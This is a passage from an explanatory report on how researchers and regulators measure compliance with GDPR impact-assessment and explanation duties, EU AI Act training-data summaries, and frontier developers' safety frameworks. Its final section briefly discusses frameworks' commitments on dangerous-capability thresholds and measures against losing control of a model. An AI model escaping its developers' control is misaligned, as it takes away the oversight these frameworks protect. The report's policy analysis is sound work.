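Failing to carry out a required DPIA can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is half the maximum for violating people's rights under Articles 15 and 22.

### What the people who write DPIAs say about them

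The most recent interview study is *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*, by Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra (2026). Between February and April 2025, they interviewed 26 professionals in 17 countries, including data protection officers, lawyers, consultants and engineers. They started with their own contacts, then asked those people to suggest others. Nineteen of the 26 were in Europe, counting Russia and Turkey. The interviews also covered privacy impact assessments, an older and often voluntary practice from which the DPIA developed, so not every answer is about the GDPR.

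Fourteen of the 26 interviewees used methods they had devised themselves, for their own organisation or for clients. This is legal, but it makes DPIAs hard to compare. Of the 24 who discussed how thorough the work was, half used a lightweight approach or had seen one used, and some of those who had seen one compared it to ticking boxes. Twelve interviewees had no explicit standard for judging whether a finished DPIA was good enough. One pointed out that a good template can get people to fill in every field without ensuring that their answers are correct.

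Half of the 26 interviewees described a short preliminary check to decide whether a project needed a DPIA. Two interviewees warned that such a check can go wrong. An employee who doesn't understand the project may fill it in incorrectly, and one who is asked only whether the project uses personal data may answer "no" even though it collects information that legally counts as personal. The organisation then has a completed form to justify not doing a DPIA.

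Of the 21 interviewees who discussed consulting the people whose data an organisation processes, 11 said this happened rarely or never. Five did consult them, for example through surveys or focus groups. Others gave cost, confidentiality or clients' lack of interest as reasons not to. The law requires consultation only where appropriate, so these omissions were not necessarily violations. A more serious complaint was that assessments often dealt with risks to the organisation instead of risks to the public. An insurer could examine at length how hackers might steal its customers' records without checking whether its software wrongly rejects claims.

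Several interviewees said organisations write the DPIA as an afterthought, when the system is already hard to change. Six said nobody reviews it once it is finished. One organisation sometimes let projects go ahead before the safeguards were ready, accepting the risk in the meantime and documenting the remaining work.

Seven of the 26 described enforcement as weak, mostly because regulators did not follow up on DPIAs. The other 19 did not necessarily think it was strong, since the researchers drew these answers partly from remarks people made while discussing other topics.

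Of the 21 interviewees who discussed sharing DPIAs outside their organisation, ten said it did not happen and five said they published them.

Wairimu and colleagues interviewed people with experience of data protection impact assessments (DPIAs), which was a sensible way to learn how the work is done. But a company that ignores Article 35 may have nobody with that experience. The interviews are good evidence that DPIAs can be superficial, late or centred on the wrong risks, but they can't be used to estimate how many organisations fail to write one.

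### Earlier studies and enforcement cases

Complaints that organisations neglect the public's interests go back to at least 2017, when van Puijenbroek and Hoepman interviewed 14 data protection officers in the Netherlands. According to Zarrabi and colleagues, the pair concluded that organisations concentrated on the consequences for their business. Interviewees were still describing this habit in 2025, which suggests that making the assessments mandatory had not ended it. The two studies are too small and too different to show whether it had become less common.

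Zarrabi and colleagues made a more direct comparison by holding discussions with 16 privacy professionals in January 2018, four months before the GDPR applied, and with ten in November 2019, some of whom had attended the first time. The later group thought people had become more aware of data protection, but they still found DPIAs difficult and considered templates more useful for demonstrating compliance than for protecting people. They also described companies that claimed to comply fully with the GDPR but offered little evidence beyond staff training.

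There is little other research to compare with these interviews. Wairimu and colleagues list nine earlier interview-based studies. Seven collected their data before the GDPR applied, and the other two covered smart-city projects in Belgium and a single medical device organisation in the United States. Iwaya and colleagues searched more widely, up to November 2023, and found 45 publications on how privacy assessments work in practice, only four of them quantitative. Some authors described the assessments as common, while others found that practitioners did not commonly know or use them.

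None of these studies reliably estimates what share of required DPIAs organisations carry out. Official reviews of the GDPR may not help much either, because their statistics are usually partial or record people's perceptions, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR's (In-)Effectiveness* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023). A survey that only asked companies whether they do DPIAs would have the same problem as the Cornell survey of New York employers, because each company would be reporting its own view of whether the duty applied.

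A regulator could measure compliance better because it has the power to demand documents. It could draw a random sample of companies, such as credit agencies, whose processing is on its own list of operations that require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), and ask each for its DPIA. The resulting rate would cover only listed processing, but the regulator would know both how many companies in the sample needed a DPIA and how many produced one.

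Fines show that violations occur, but not how often. In 2019 Sweden's regulator fined a school board in Skellefteå 200,000 kronor for testing facial recognition to take attendance. The board's breaches included an inadequate data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and a failure to consult the regulator. In 2021 Italy's regulator fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over its management of riders, which relied on algorithms to score them and assign work. Foodinho's breaches included failing to carry out a DPIA. Each fine covered several violations, so neither shows how large a fine a missing or inadequate DPIA would bring by itself.

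### Why 0.4% is not a compliance rate

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, found evidence of a DPIA in only 0.4% of AI incidents, but this figure is easy to misread. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of AI failures and harms. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, excluding scams, misinformation and other cases they considered irrelevant. They then used automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had met various duties under the GDPR, the EU AI Act and a voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

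The analysis relied largely on keywords, such as "recall" or "shutdown" for the withdrawal of a system. The paper lists indicators for the other duties in a table but gives none for DPIAs, so a reader cannot tell what counted as evidence of one. In any case, the analysis could detect only DPIAs that somebody had mentioned. A journalist reporting that a chatbot gave dangerous advice has little reason to mention an internal risk assessment, and may be unable to know whether one exists. The 0.4% therefore measures how often DPIAs come up in public accounts of AI failures.

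The denominator is also wrong for a compliance rate. The researchers found that the GDPR applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents. The figure of 0.4% matches two incidents out of 480, and no whole number out of 219 rounds to it, so it seems to include 261 incidents to which the law did not apply. Two out of 219 would be 0.9%. Even 219 would be too large a denominator if some of those incidents involved processing that was not high-risk. The incidents are also a sample of things that went wrong.

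The paper's broader result for the GDPR is more cautious and more informative:

| Classification of the 219 incidents | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 3.7% | 8 |
| Non-compliant | 4.1% | 9 |
| Not enough evidence | 92.2% | 202 |

The share of compliant incidents could be anywhere from 4%, if all the unclear cases were violations, to 96%, if none were. This is null compliance again, on a larger scale than in New York. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise that a lack of public documents may reflect either a real failure or a gap in reporting. But they later list DPIAs as "99.6% absent", which readers could easily take to mean that organisations had not written them.

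### Internal detection and compliance

Mumtaz and colleagues consider another result their most important. Organisations detected 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, regulators and other outsiders revealed the remaining 456. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The researchers classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partly compliant with this article, compared with 5.3% of the others. They suggest that organisations able to make only one improvement should start with internal monitoring.

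Part of the gap comes from the coding, though the advice may still be good. The researchers used monitoring keywords and the way the incident was detected to decide whether an organisation had complied with Article 72. They then compared compliance between groups defined by how the incident was detected, so an organisation's group partly determined whether it counted as compliant.

Suppose two companies sell similar diagnostic tools to hospitals and monitor them equally well. One company's monitoring system catches an error. At the other company, a patient notices an error first and tells a newspaper. Only the first incident counts as internally detected, and that also helps classify the first company as compliant. The two companies would look different even though their monitoring was equally good.

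The comparison under the NIST framework fits this explanation. Monitoring was only one of the five things the researchers coded there, and the gap was much smaller, with 96% of internally detected incidents showing high or moderate alignment, against 58% of the rest. The researchers warn that the group of 24 is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. They also note that problems companies find and fix quietly may never reach the database.

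The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, so no company could have broken Article 72 in 2021. For incidents before the Act applied, the study can at most show whether organisations were already doing what the law would later require.

### Asking websites for data and insurers for reasons

Access requests avoid some of these problems, because the researcher sees the document itself. They work best for testing the basic right to a copy of one's personal data, which applies to every organisation that holds such data. For *Needle in the Haystack*, Pöhn, Mörsdorf and Hommel (2023) requested data from 27 websites and apps between September 2022 and March 2023. Six (22%) never answered, and others sent too little data or a download link that expired early.

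This is close to a true compliance rate, although the sample was small and mostly very popular services. Some of the failures are debatable. The researchers marked the messaging app Signal as not having answered, but Signal says it has no access to its users' messages or files. They also counted the retailer Otto as a failure, though it had deactivated their test account before they could send the request.

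Many large websites have a button for downloading personal data, but questions about how a company reached a decision are harder to answer automatically. Dexe and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, put such a question to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. They recruited one customer of each insurer, mostly through personal contacts, to send a translation of the same letter, which cited the GDPR and asked how the company had set the price of the customer's home insurance. The researchers chose home insurance because many companies sell similar policies and the price does not depend on sensitive data. The insurers did not know they were part of a study, so they had no reason to take special care.

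The requests went out between December 2018 and May 2021. The table is based on the study's results for each company.

| Insurer's response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never replied | 2 | 8% |
| Replied without naming anything that affected the price | 3 | 12% |
| Named factors but did not explain how any of them affected the price | 17 | 65% |
| Explained the effect of at least one factor | 4 | 15% |

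Insurers typically listed the customer's address, age, household size and past claims, and said the formula was confidential. The better replies also explained how at least one factor affected the price. One Danish insurer wrote that customers in areas with few burglaries paid less than those in areas with many. Two others in Denmark told the customer exactly which price reductions they had applied, but only one described the general reasoning. The fastest and slowest replies both came from Sweden, after two hours and two and a half months respectively. The GDPR normally allows one month.

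The researchers found no clear pattern by country or by the insurer's size, age or ownership. Some companies that cited business secrets still gave a detailed answer and withheld only the formula, perhaps because they had understood the question better than the others. Dexe and colleagues also describe an earlier study of similar design, in which Sørum and Presthus approached 15 consumer companies and none explained its algorithms.

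It is unclear whether the GDPR required the insurers to explain their pricing, so the 15% figure can't be read as a compliance rate. Under Article 15, companies must explain the logic behind automated decisions "at least in those cases" that Article 22 covers. On a narrow reading, the duty applies only in those cases, and the price of home insurance may not affect customers significantly enough to qualify. On a broad reading, it applies to automated decisions in general. Dexe and colleagues found that the different language versions of the GDPR could support different readings. The duty may therefore have applied to all 26 insurers or to none of them, and some may have told their customers more than the law required.

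### What regulators know about the replies

In *The right of access in automated decision-making*, Custers and Heijne (2022) used a questionnaire to ask the data protection authorities of 30 European countries what organisations generally provide when an access request concerns automated decisions, and what they ought to provide. They received answers from 21 authorities. Regulators hear about access requests when people complain.

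| Type of information | Generally provided | Essential |
|---|---|---|
| Data collected from the person | 100% | 88% |
| Categories or profiles in which the organisation has placed the person | 58% | 88% |
| Description of how the algorithm works | 30% | 69% |
| The algorithm's code | 0% | 6% |

Only ten authorities answered the question of whether organisations describe how their algorithms work, and seven said no. Regulators learn about replies to access requests mainly from dissatisfied people, who are unlikely to be typical, so the authorities' answers are only an informed impression of common practice. They are consistent with what the insurers' customers experienced.

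More surprisingly, the last column shows that nearly a third of the authorities that answered did not consider a description of how the algorithm works essential, although the GDPR expressly requires information about its logic. Custers and Heijne could not explain why. An organisation in those countries might reasonably have concluded that its regulator would not insist on such a description.

Complaints added little pressure either. About half of the authorities kept separate statistics on complaints about access, and only two could identify any complaints about automated decisions. Malta's authority had received one, before the GDPR applied. Spain's concerned a bank customer who could not get a credit card or a full explanation of why, and the Spanish authority ordered the bank to answer completely. As with hiring software in New York, people cannot easily complain about an automated decision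 if they do not know a machine made it.

Ten of the 21 authorities said that organisations cite trade secrets or intellectual property when people complain about access. The GDPR allows organisations to protect these interests, but not by refusing all information. France's regulator, which requires organisations to give reasons, told the researchers that some cited trade secrets without explaining how an answer would reveal any.

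### How the word "solely" lets firms avoid Article 22

At least four of the insurers in the study by Dexe and colleagues denied that they had made an automated decision. One Finnish insurer described its price as an offer, not a decision. Another said that software calculated the price but that an employee took part and made the final decision. A Polish insurer called its system's role "auxiliary". A Danish insurer said it did not use automated decision-making but explained in some detail how it calculated prices.

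These statements may all have been true, and they matter legally because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee makes the decision, the company can argue that the customer has no right under Article 22 to human intervention or to contest the outcome. On the narrow reading of Article 15, the company does not have to explain the logic either. Unlike the company, the customer does not know how much the employee contributed. An employer can make a similar argument under Local Law 144 by saying that its recruiters give a score no more weight than an interview.

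This limit could exclude most of the decisions people worry about, because in high-stakes cases software usually advises a person who formally decides (*Accountable Artificial Intelligence*). The EU's earlier Data Protection Directive had a similar provision, which organisations and courts applied so rarely that lawyers called it a "dead letter". According to *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), it is plausible that Article 22 would rarely be applied either.

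A reasonable argument for the limit is that applicants need less special protection when a person considers each case carefully, because that person can notice unusual circumstances and correct the software's mistakes. The argument fails when the person approves whatever the software recommends.

### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to rely on a person's formal role in a decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that sells banks scores estimating how likely people are to repay a loan. An applicant whom a lender had turned down asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but refused to reveal how it weighted the data, arguing that the lender had made the decision.

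The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The court reasoned that the applicant could otherwise be left without protection, because the lender would not know how SCHUFA had produced the score, and SCHUFA could say it was not responsible for explaining the refusal.

The test is therefore how much the score influenced the outcome, and a human signature at the bank no longer settles the matter. A lender that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with a low score very probably draws strongly on the score, even if an employee reads every file. If it instead rejects 60 of them after examining their income and debts, the answer is less clear. The court set no percentage, and an applicant would need the lender's records to argue that the score strongly influenced the decision.

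The ruling's effect is also less clear when one company both calculates a result and approves it. If an insurer calculates a price and its own employee approves it, the insurer has all the information needed to explain the price, so the gap that concerned the court does not arise. The insurer could still argue that its employee made the decision. A regulator might respond by asking how often employees change the price.

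AlgoSoc (2024), a research programme on automated decisions, noted that the SCHUFA ruling did not settle what a company has to explain. A second case was then pending, in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025, the court held that the company must explain, in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data to reach the result. Sending a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

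The judgment also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to refuse an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides whether the company may withhold it. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule.

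By this standard, the 17 insurers that listed factors without explaining their effect gave too little information, if Article 22 covered their prices. The insurers' replies and the regulators' answers to Custers and Heijne predate both rulings, so neither study can show whether companies now explain more.

Even companies that want to comply may struggle to write a good explanation. For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several computer-generated explanations of a credit decision. Some listed how much each piece of data had contributed to the result. Others described a similar applicant who got a different result, which resembles the court's suggestion about changing the data. The researchers could not conclude from nine questionnaires and six interviews that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. The experts found the explanations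 hard to understand and thought they left out important information.

Article 86 of the AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decisionmaking* describes how a person can ask the organisation using an AI system what role the system played in a decision and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, so an organisation could not avoid it just by having an employee sign the result. The organisation could still argue that its system was not high-risk.

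## Counting the documents that AI model developers must publish in the EU

Developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of what they trained each model on. Researchers can therefore search for these summaries, which they cannot do for most DPIAs. For most of the first year, researchers found very few. In January 2026, more than five months after the duty took effect, they found none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. All six had published at least one by August, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty, but many of their models still lack one.

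### What the summary must contain

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to use an official template. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty took effect. Slaughter and May's *EU AI Office publishes template for summarising GPAI training content*, a law firm's note, describes its three parts:

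- general information about the developer, the model, and the types and rough amount of training data;
- the sources of the data, including public and private datasets, web pages, users and synthetic data, which is data that another model has generated;
- the steps taken to respect copyright holders' opt-outs and to remove illegal content.

For web pages, the developer must describe the crawlers it used (programs that collect pages automatically), say when they collected the data, and summarise the top 10% of domain names by the amount of content taken. The last requirement is lighter for smaller companies. A newspaper publisher could use this information to check whether a model had learned from its articles. The developer must post the summary on its website and wherever it distributes the model by the day the model goes on the EU market.

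Developers have until August 2027 for models they released before 2 August 2025, and open-source models are not exempt.

### Five documents in January 2026

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) made the first systematic search for these summaries in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. They used search engines and chatbots, then looked by hand through model pages, legal pages and technical reports. They began with the six large developers and found no summaries, so they turned to an index of open-source models. By 20 January (the paper's abstract gives 12 January) they had found four. They also assessed a file from Microsoft's Phi-4 model that followed the template's structure but did not mention the AI Act.

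The researchers graded the documents by splitting the template into 242 small checks, such as whether a document named the developer and, separately, whether it gave the developer's contact details. Each document scored 1, 0.5 or 0 on each check, and important items counted for more. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness made up a "transparency" grade, and scores for accessibility and comprehension made up a "usefulness" grade.

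| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 93% (A) | 97% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash | 88% (B+) | 71% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87% (B+) | 95% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 83% (B+) | 86% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33% (D) | 25% (F) |

When asked whether it had trained Phi-4 on public data, Microsoft replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft had released Phi-4 before August 2025, so it did not yet have to publish a summary of the model's training data.

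The percentages measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much the public learns. Bria AI could score well with a short document because it trained its model only on licensed data, about which the template requires little information. The researchers also counted optional fields as compulsory, to reward developers who completed them, so a middling score does not necessarily indicate a breach. They could not compare the summaries with the training data, so a detailed but false summary might have earned an A. One researcher scored the summaries and a second reviewed the scores with the first, which is a weaker check than having two people score separately.

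### Late, or not yet due

A developer that had released no new model since August 2025 had nothing to publish in January, so the absence of all six large developers does not by itself prove six violations. Three of them were late, however, because they had released new models. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), by Open Future, a think tank that campaigns for openness about training data, points out that OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, Google released Gemini 3 in November and Mistral released its 3-series models in early December. OpenAI and Google had included only very brief descriptions of the training data in their models' documentation.

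Anthropic appears to have been late as well. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, runs a website called *GPAI Training Transparency*, which lists models that the lab thinks are missing a required summary. The list includes Claude Opus 4.1 and five later Anthropic models.

The evidence on Meta and xAI is less clear. Neither has a model on the list, and Meta may have had nothing due in January. But a model comes off the list once its developer publishes a summary, even a late one, so absence from the list doesn't prove that either company met its deadlines.

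### A year of dialogue

The duty was binding throughout this period, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it. According to Wilson Sonsini, the office spent the year supporting developers, receiving information from them and holding "technical compliance dialogues", its preferred first step. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the office, calls the office's approach that year "very cooperative" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

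There were reasons to be patient with developers. They had seen the final template only days before they had to use it, and some of the rules were unclear. Even Blankvoort and colleagues could not tell what a developer must publish when it modifies an older model that has no summary. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements.

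Four much smaller organisations, however, had already completed the form. Their summaries show that it was usable, though large developers may have found it more burdensome. The comparison is imperfect because several of the four make a point of being open about their data and probably had less to lose by describing it. In March, two months after the first search, Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate* (2026) still reported no summaries for the leading commercial models.

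### More summaries when enforcement began

The number of summaries found rose quickly in the summer of 2026. Maynard, who built an independent dataset of the summaries, found them for 11 models in July. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, five days after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, covered 39. The count on the lab's website had reached 80 by early December.

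| Date in 2026 | Counted by | Summaries found | Models thought to lack one | Large developers with at least one, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Blankvoort and colleagues | 4 | No count | 0 |
| July | Maynard | 11 | No count | 3 |
| 7 August | AI Accountability Lab | 39 | 20 | 6 |
| Early December | AI Accountability Lab | 80 | 46 | 6 |

The searches differed in method, so some of the increase may reflect better searching. But the timing points strongly to the enforcement date. In July, Anthropic, Mistral and xAI still had no summaries on the template. All three had published by 7 August, though Mistral was at least seven months late for its 3-series models. OpenAI last updated its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) on 29 July and its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) on 30 July. Both are marked as version 1, but OpenAI may have first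 posted them before those dates. The duty and the template had not changed since July, and the main difference in August was that the AI Office could now enforce the duty.

It did so on 24 August, when it sent its first formal requests for information. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. The commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests went to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a formal request can receive a second one and then a fine.

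Chinese developers may have responded to the Commission's requests. In early August the lab found a summary from only one of them, MiniMax. By December it had also found summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. The Commission has not named the companies it wrote to, so it is unclear whether the requests prompted these summaries.

### Counting developers or counting models

All six large developers now have at least one summary, so the rate is 100% by company, but it is much lower by model. In August, 39 of 59 models, or 66%, had a summary. In December the lab had found 80 summaries and thought 46 were missing, so 80 of 126 models, or 63%, had one. The number of summaries roughly doubled in those four months, but the number the lab thought were missing grew slightly faster.

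The 63% is only a rough guide to compliance. Some of the 80 summaries were not yet due, including Microsoft's for Phi-1, Phi-2 and other models that are several years old. If a dozen were not yet due, leaving them out would lower the rate to 60%. The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and it has surprising gaps. In August the lab named Alibaba and Moonshot among the Chinese developers with notable recent models, but its December page lists no model from either company, with or without a summary. The page also omits GPT-5.

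Developers can also disagree with the lab about what counts as a separate model. Google has two summaries on the December page and 14 models on the missing list. It writes its summaries for whole families, such as "Gemini Pro", and may believe that they already cover some of the 14. The lab objects that a developer can train models within a family differently. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a modest modification of Luna, OpenAI may not have to publish another summary. Outsiders would need to know how OpenAI built the two models to judge whether it does.

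The six Claude models without summaries are versions 4.1 to 4.6, and every later version on the page has one. Anthropic seems to have started with its newer models and not published summaries for the earlier ones.

### Vague answers and trade secrets

The later summaries are generally worse than the first ones. In December, none from the six large developers had a grade above C+ for either transparency or usefulness, while small open developers such as the French company Pleias earned A and A+. These are the lab's own grades, on a scale that its researchers designed, and Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, funded the original study. Specific omissions are stronger evidence because anyone can check them against the template. In its August review, the AI Accountability Lab found that:

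- no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for the main ones;
- most developers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which edition they had used;
- some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners could not tell which ones to block;
- Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it did.

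The summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

Developers' main argument against giving more detail is that it would expose trade secrets. They spend heavily on choosing data, and a ranking of their largest web sources could help a competitor copy the mixture. The template already accommodates this concern by requiring less detail about licensed data than about public datasets. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* also criticises it for allowing broad ranges where the think tank had proposed precise figures. Rights holders such as the European Writers' Council argue that the template requires too little disclosure for them to enforce their rights.

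Secrecy is a reasonable ground for keeping some entries short, but not for publishing nothing. It also does not explain every omission. For example, crawlers normally identify themselves to the websites they visit, so their names are not much of a secret. Developers may also fear litigation. The lab found that no summary mentioned any of the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. A developer that named one could give plaintiffs evidence, much as a New York employer could by publishing an unfavourable bias audit.

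California's Training Data Transparency Act requires only a "high-level summary", and OpenAI and Anthropic had published theirs by January 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Both described their data in general terms and withheld details of particular datasets. Neither had completed the more detailed European form by then, which suggests that the level of detail was a large part of the obstacle.

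Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that even a complete list of sources would not reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. A copyright holder mainly needs to know whether a work was included, but a researcher studying bias may also need to know why the developer kept some pages and discarded others.

### What smaller developers write about the Act

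Hundreds of thousands of people and organisations share models on Hugging Face, the largest platform for distributing them. Each model, dataset or demonstration app can have a "card", a page where its owner describes it. For *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million cards in September 2026 for references to the Act. They removed false matches by hand, such as cards about the Arosi language, whose code, "aia", is also an abbreviation of "AI Act".

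Only 1,394 cards, about one in 3,000, mentioned the Act. They belonged to 1,012 models, 211 datasets and 171 apps. In 1,128 of the cards (81%), the owner made a short statement about compliance or responsibility, often just a sentence or two. Some owners declared that they complied and others said compliance was up to the user, but few explained how anyone had complied.

The one in 3,000 is not a compliance rate, because many items on the platform are not general-purpose models and many others are old. The researchers stress that whether an item mentions the Act does not show whether its developer complied. They searched only cards, discussions and descriptions of changes, so they could have missed a summary in a separate file, such as the one the Swiss AI Initiative published for Apertus.

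On nine cards, the owners claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. Not all of these claims were wrong, but one owner had clearly misread the rules. The owner argued that the model was not general-purpose because its training had used fewer than 10^23 computing operations, and described this figure as the Act's threshold. The figure is not in the Act's definition but in the Commission's guidelines, which give it as a non-binding indication. A correct claim of this kind would remove only the duties on general-purpose models, and other duties could still apply to how people use the model.

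Nine cards are too few to show that such mistakes are common. An owner who wrongly believes the Act does not apply is also unlikely to mention the Act, so a search would miss most of these mistakes.

Developers without lawyers can use free online compliance checkers, most of which ask about a system and list the rules that apply. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Nine covered whether a model poses systemic risk, but only seven covered Article 53, which includes the duty to publish a training summary. A developer who relied on one of the other five might not learn of that duty.

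The researchers also ran six invented cases, including a company that sells access to a general-purpose model, through eight of the checkers. On average, 65% of the sentences in the 48 reports contained a hedge such as "may" or "likely". For the Commission's own checker, the figure was 83%. Some of this caution is justified, because the answer can depend on facts the checker does not have, but the reports often left out which missing fact would settle the question. Most sentences with words like "must" or "should" named a duty without describing a step the user could take.

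Poor guidance of this kind could plausibly lead a small developer to overlook a duty, although the researchers did not check whether this had happened to any real developers. Poor guidance is a much less convincing explanation for the large companies, which have legal departments and were in contact with the AI Office.

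## Frontier developers' safety frameworks: scoring them and tracking their changes

A safety framework consists mostly of promises, unlike a training-data summary, which describes work a developer has already done. The developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, which results would worry it and what it would then do. Researchers have scored these promises and tracked how developers revise them. In February 2026 a watchdog group made the first public allegation that a developer had broken its framework and thereby violated California's SB 53.

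### How voluntary promises gained legal force

At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve did so. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral, had not. The promise was voluntary, so no regulator could penalise them.

SB 53 changed this for large developers in January 2026. Their frameworks must now describe how they approach ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, security against theft, and risks from models they use internally. Developers decide what to promise on each topic but must then keep those promises.

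In Europe, frameworks gained legal effect through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. Signatories must give the AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. The AI Office can therefore judge a framework's content against those criteria, whereas California's Attorney General can mostly enforce only what the developer chose to write.

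The case for letting developers write their own commitments is that they know their models best and a statute would soon be out of date. But this approach also rewards vagueness. Suppose one company promises that outside experts will test every new model for its usefulness in making biological weapons, and another writes that it "may consider" outside testing. If neither arranges any tests, only the company that made the firm promise has clearly broken its framework.

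### Scoring twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% if it covered the criterion moderately well and 100% if it met the highest standard. A firm commitment scored more than a statement that the company "may" do something.

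One criterion was whether the company had described the most harm it would accept. xAI scored 50% because it gave a figure for misuse of its models, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10% because it referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term.

Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%.

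| Area | Lowest score | Median | Highest score | Best of all companies combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 7% | 16% | 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 5% | 17% | 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 5% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 7% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 8% | 18% | 34% | 54% |

The last column gives the score a hypothetical company would get if it copied the best-scoring framework for each criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median, and reaching it would require only promises that other companies have already made. This is good evidence that impossible demands don't fully explain the low scores. However, 16 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the leading five, which may find it easier to make ambitious promises because they are less likely to build models that test them.

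Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored no more than 10%. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

Stelling and colleagues scored only the frameworks, so a careful company with a terse document would score worse than a company that ignored a detailed one. They point out that xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, where such results usually appear. The choice of evidence also affects the rankings. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, but AI Lab Watch, a website that also considers companies' other safety practices, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Scoring also takes judgement, although the researchers published their reasons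 for all 780 scores. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third.

### Why a low score is not a breach

SB 53 sets no minimum quality for a framework. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could comply with a framework that scored 18%, as long as it covered all ten topics, even briefly, and did what it had promised.

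The scores also describe documents from before the law took effect, and Anthropic has since replaced the version that the researchers scored, in February 2026. Some of the 12 companies may be too small for the law's main duties to apply. To measure compliance, a researcher would have to determine which companies the law covers and check whether each one's current framework addresses all ten topics. Leaving out a topic could be a violation, but covering it weakly or vaguely would be much harder to challenge.

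A low score is closer to a legal problem in Europe, because the code has its own criteria. Stelling and colleagues note that some of their criteria are similar to the code's, but they did not map one set to the other, so their percentages do not measure compliance with the code either.

### Measuring changes that developers do not announce

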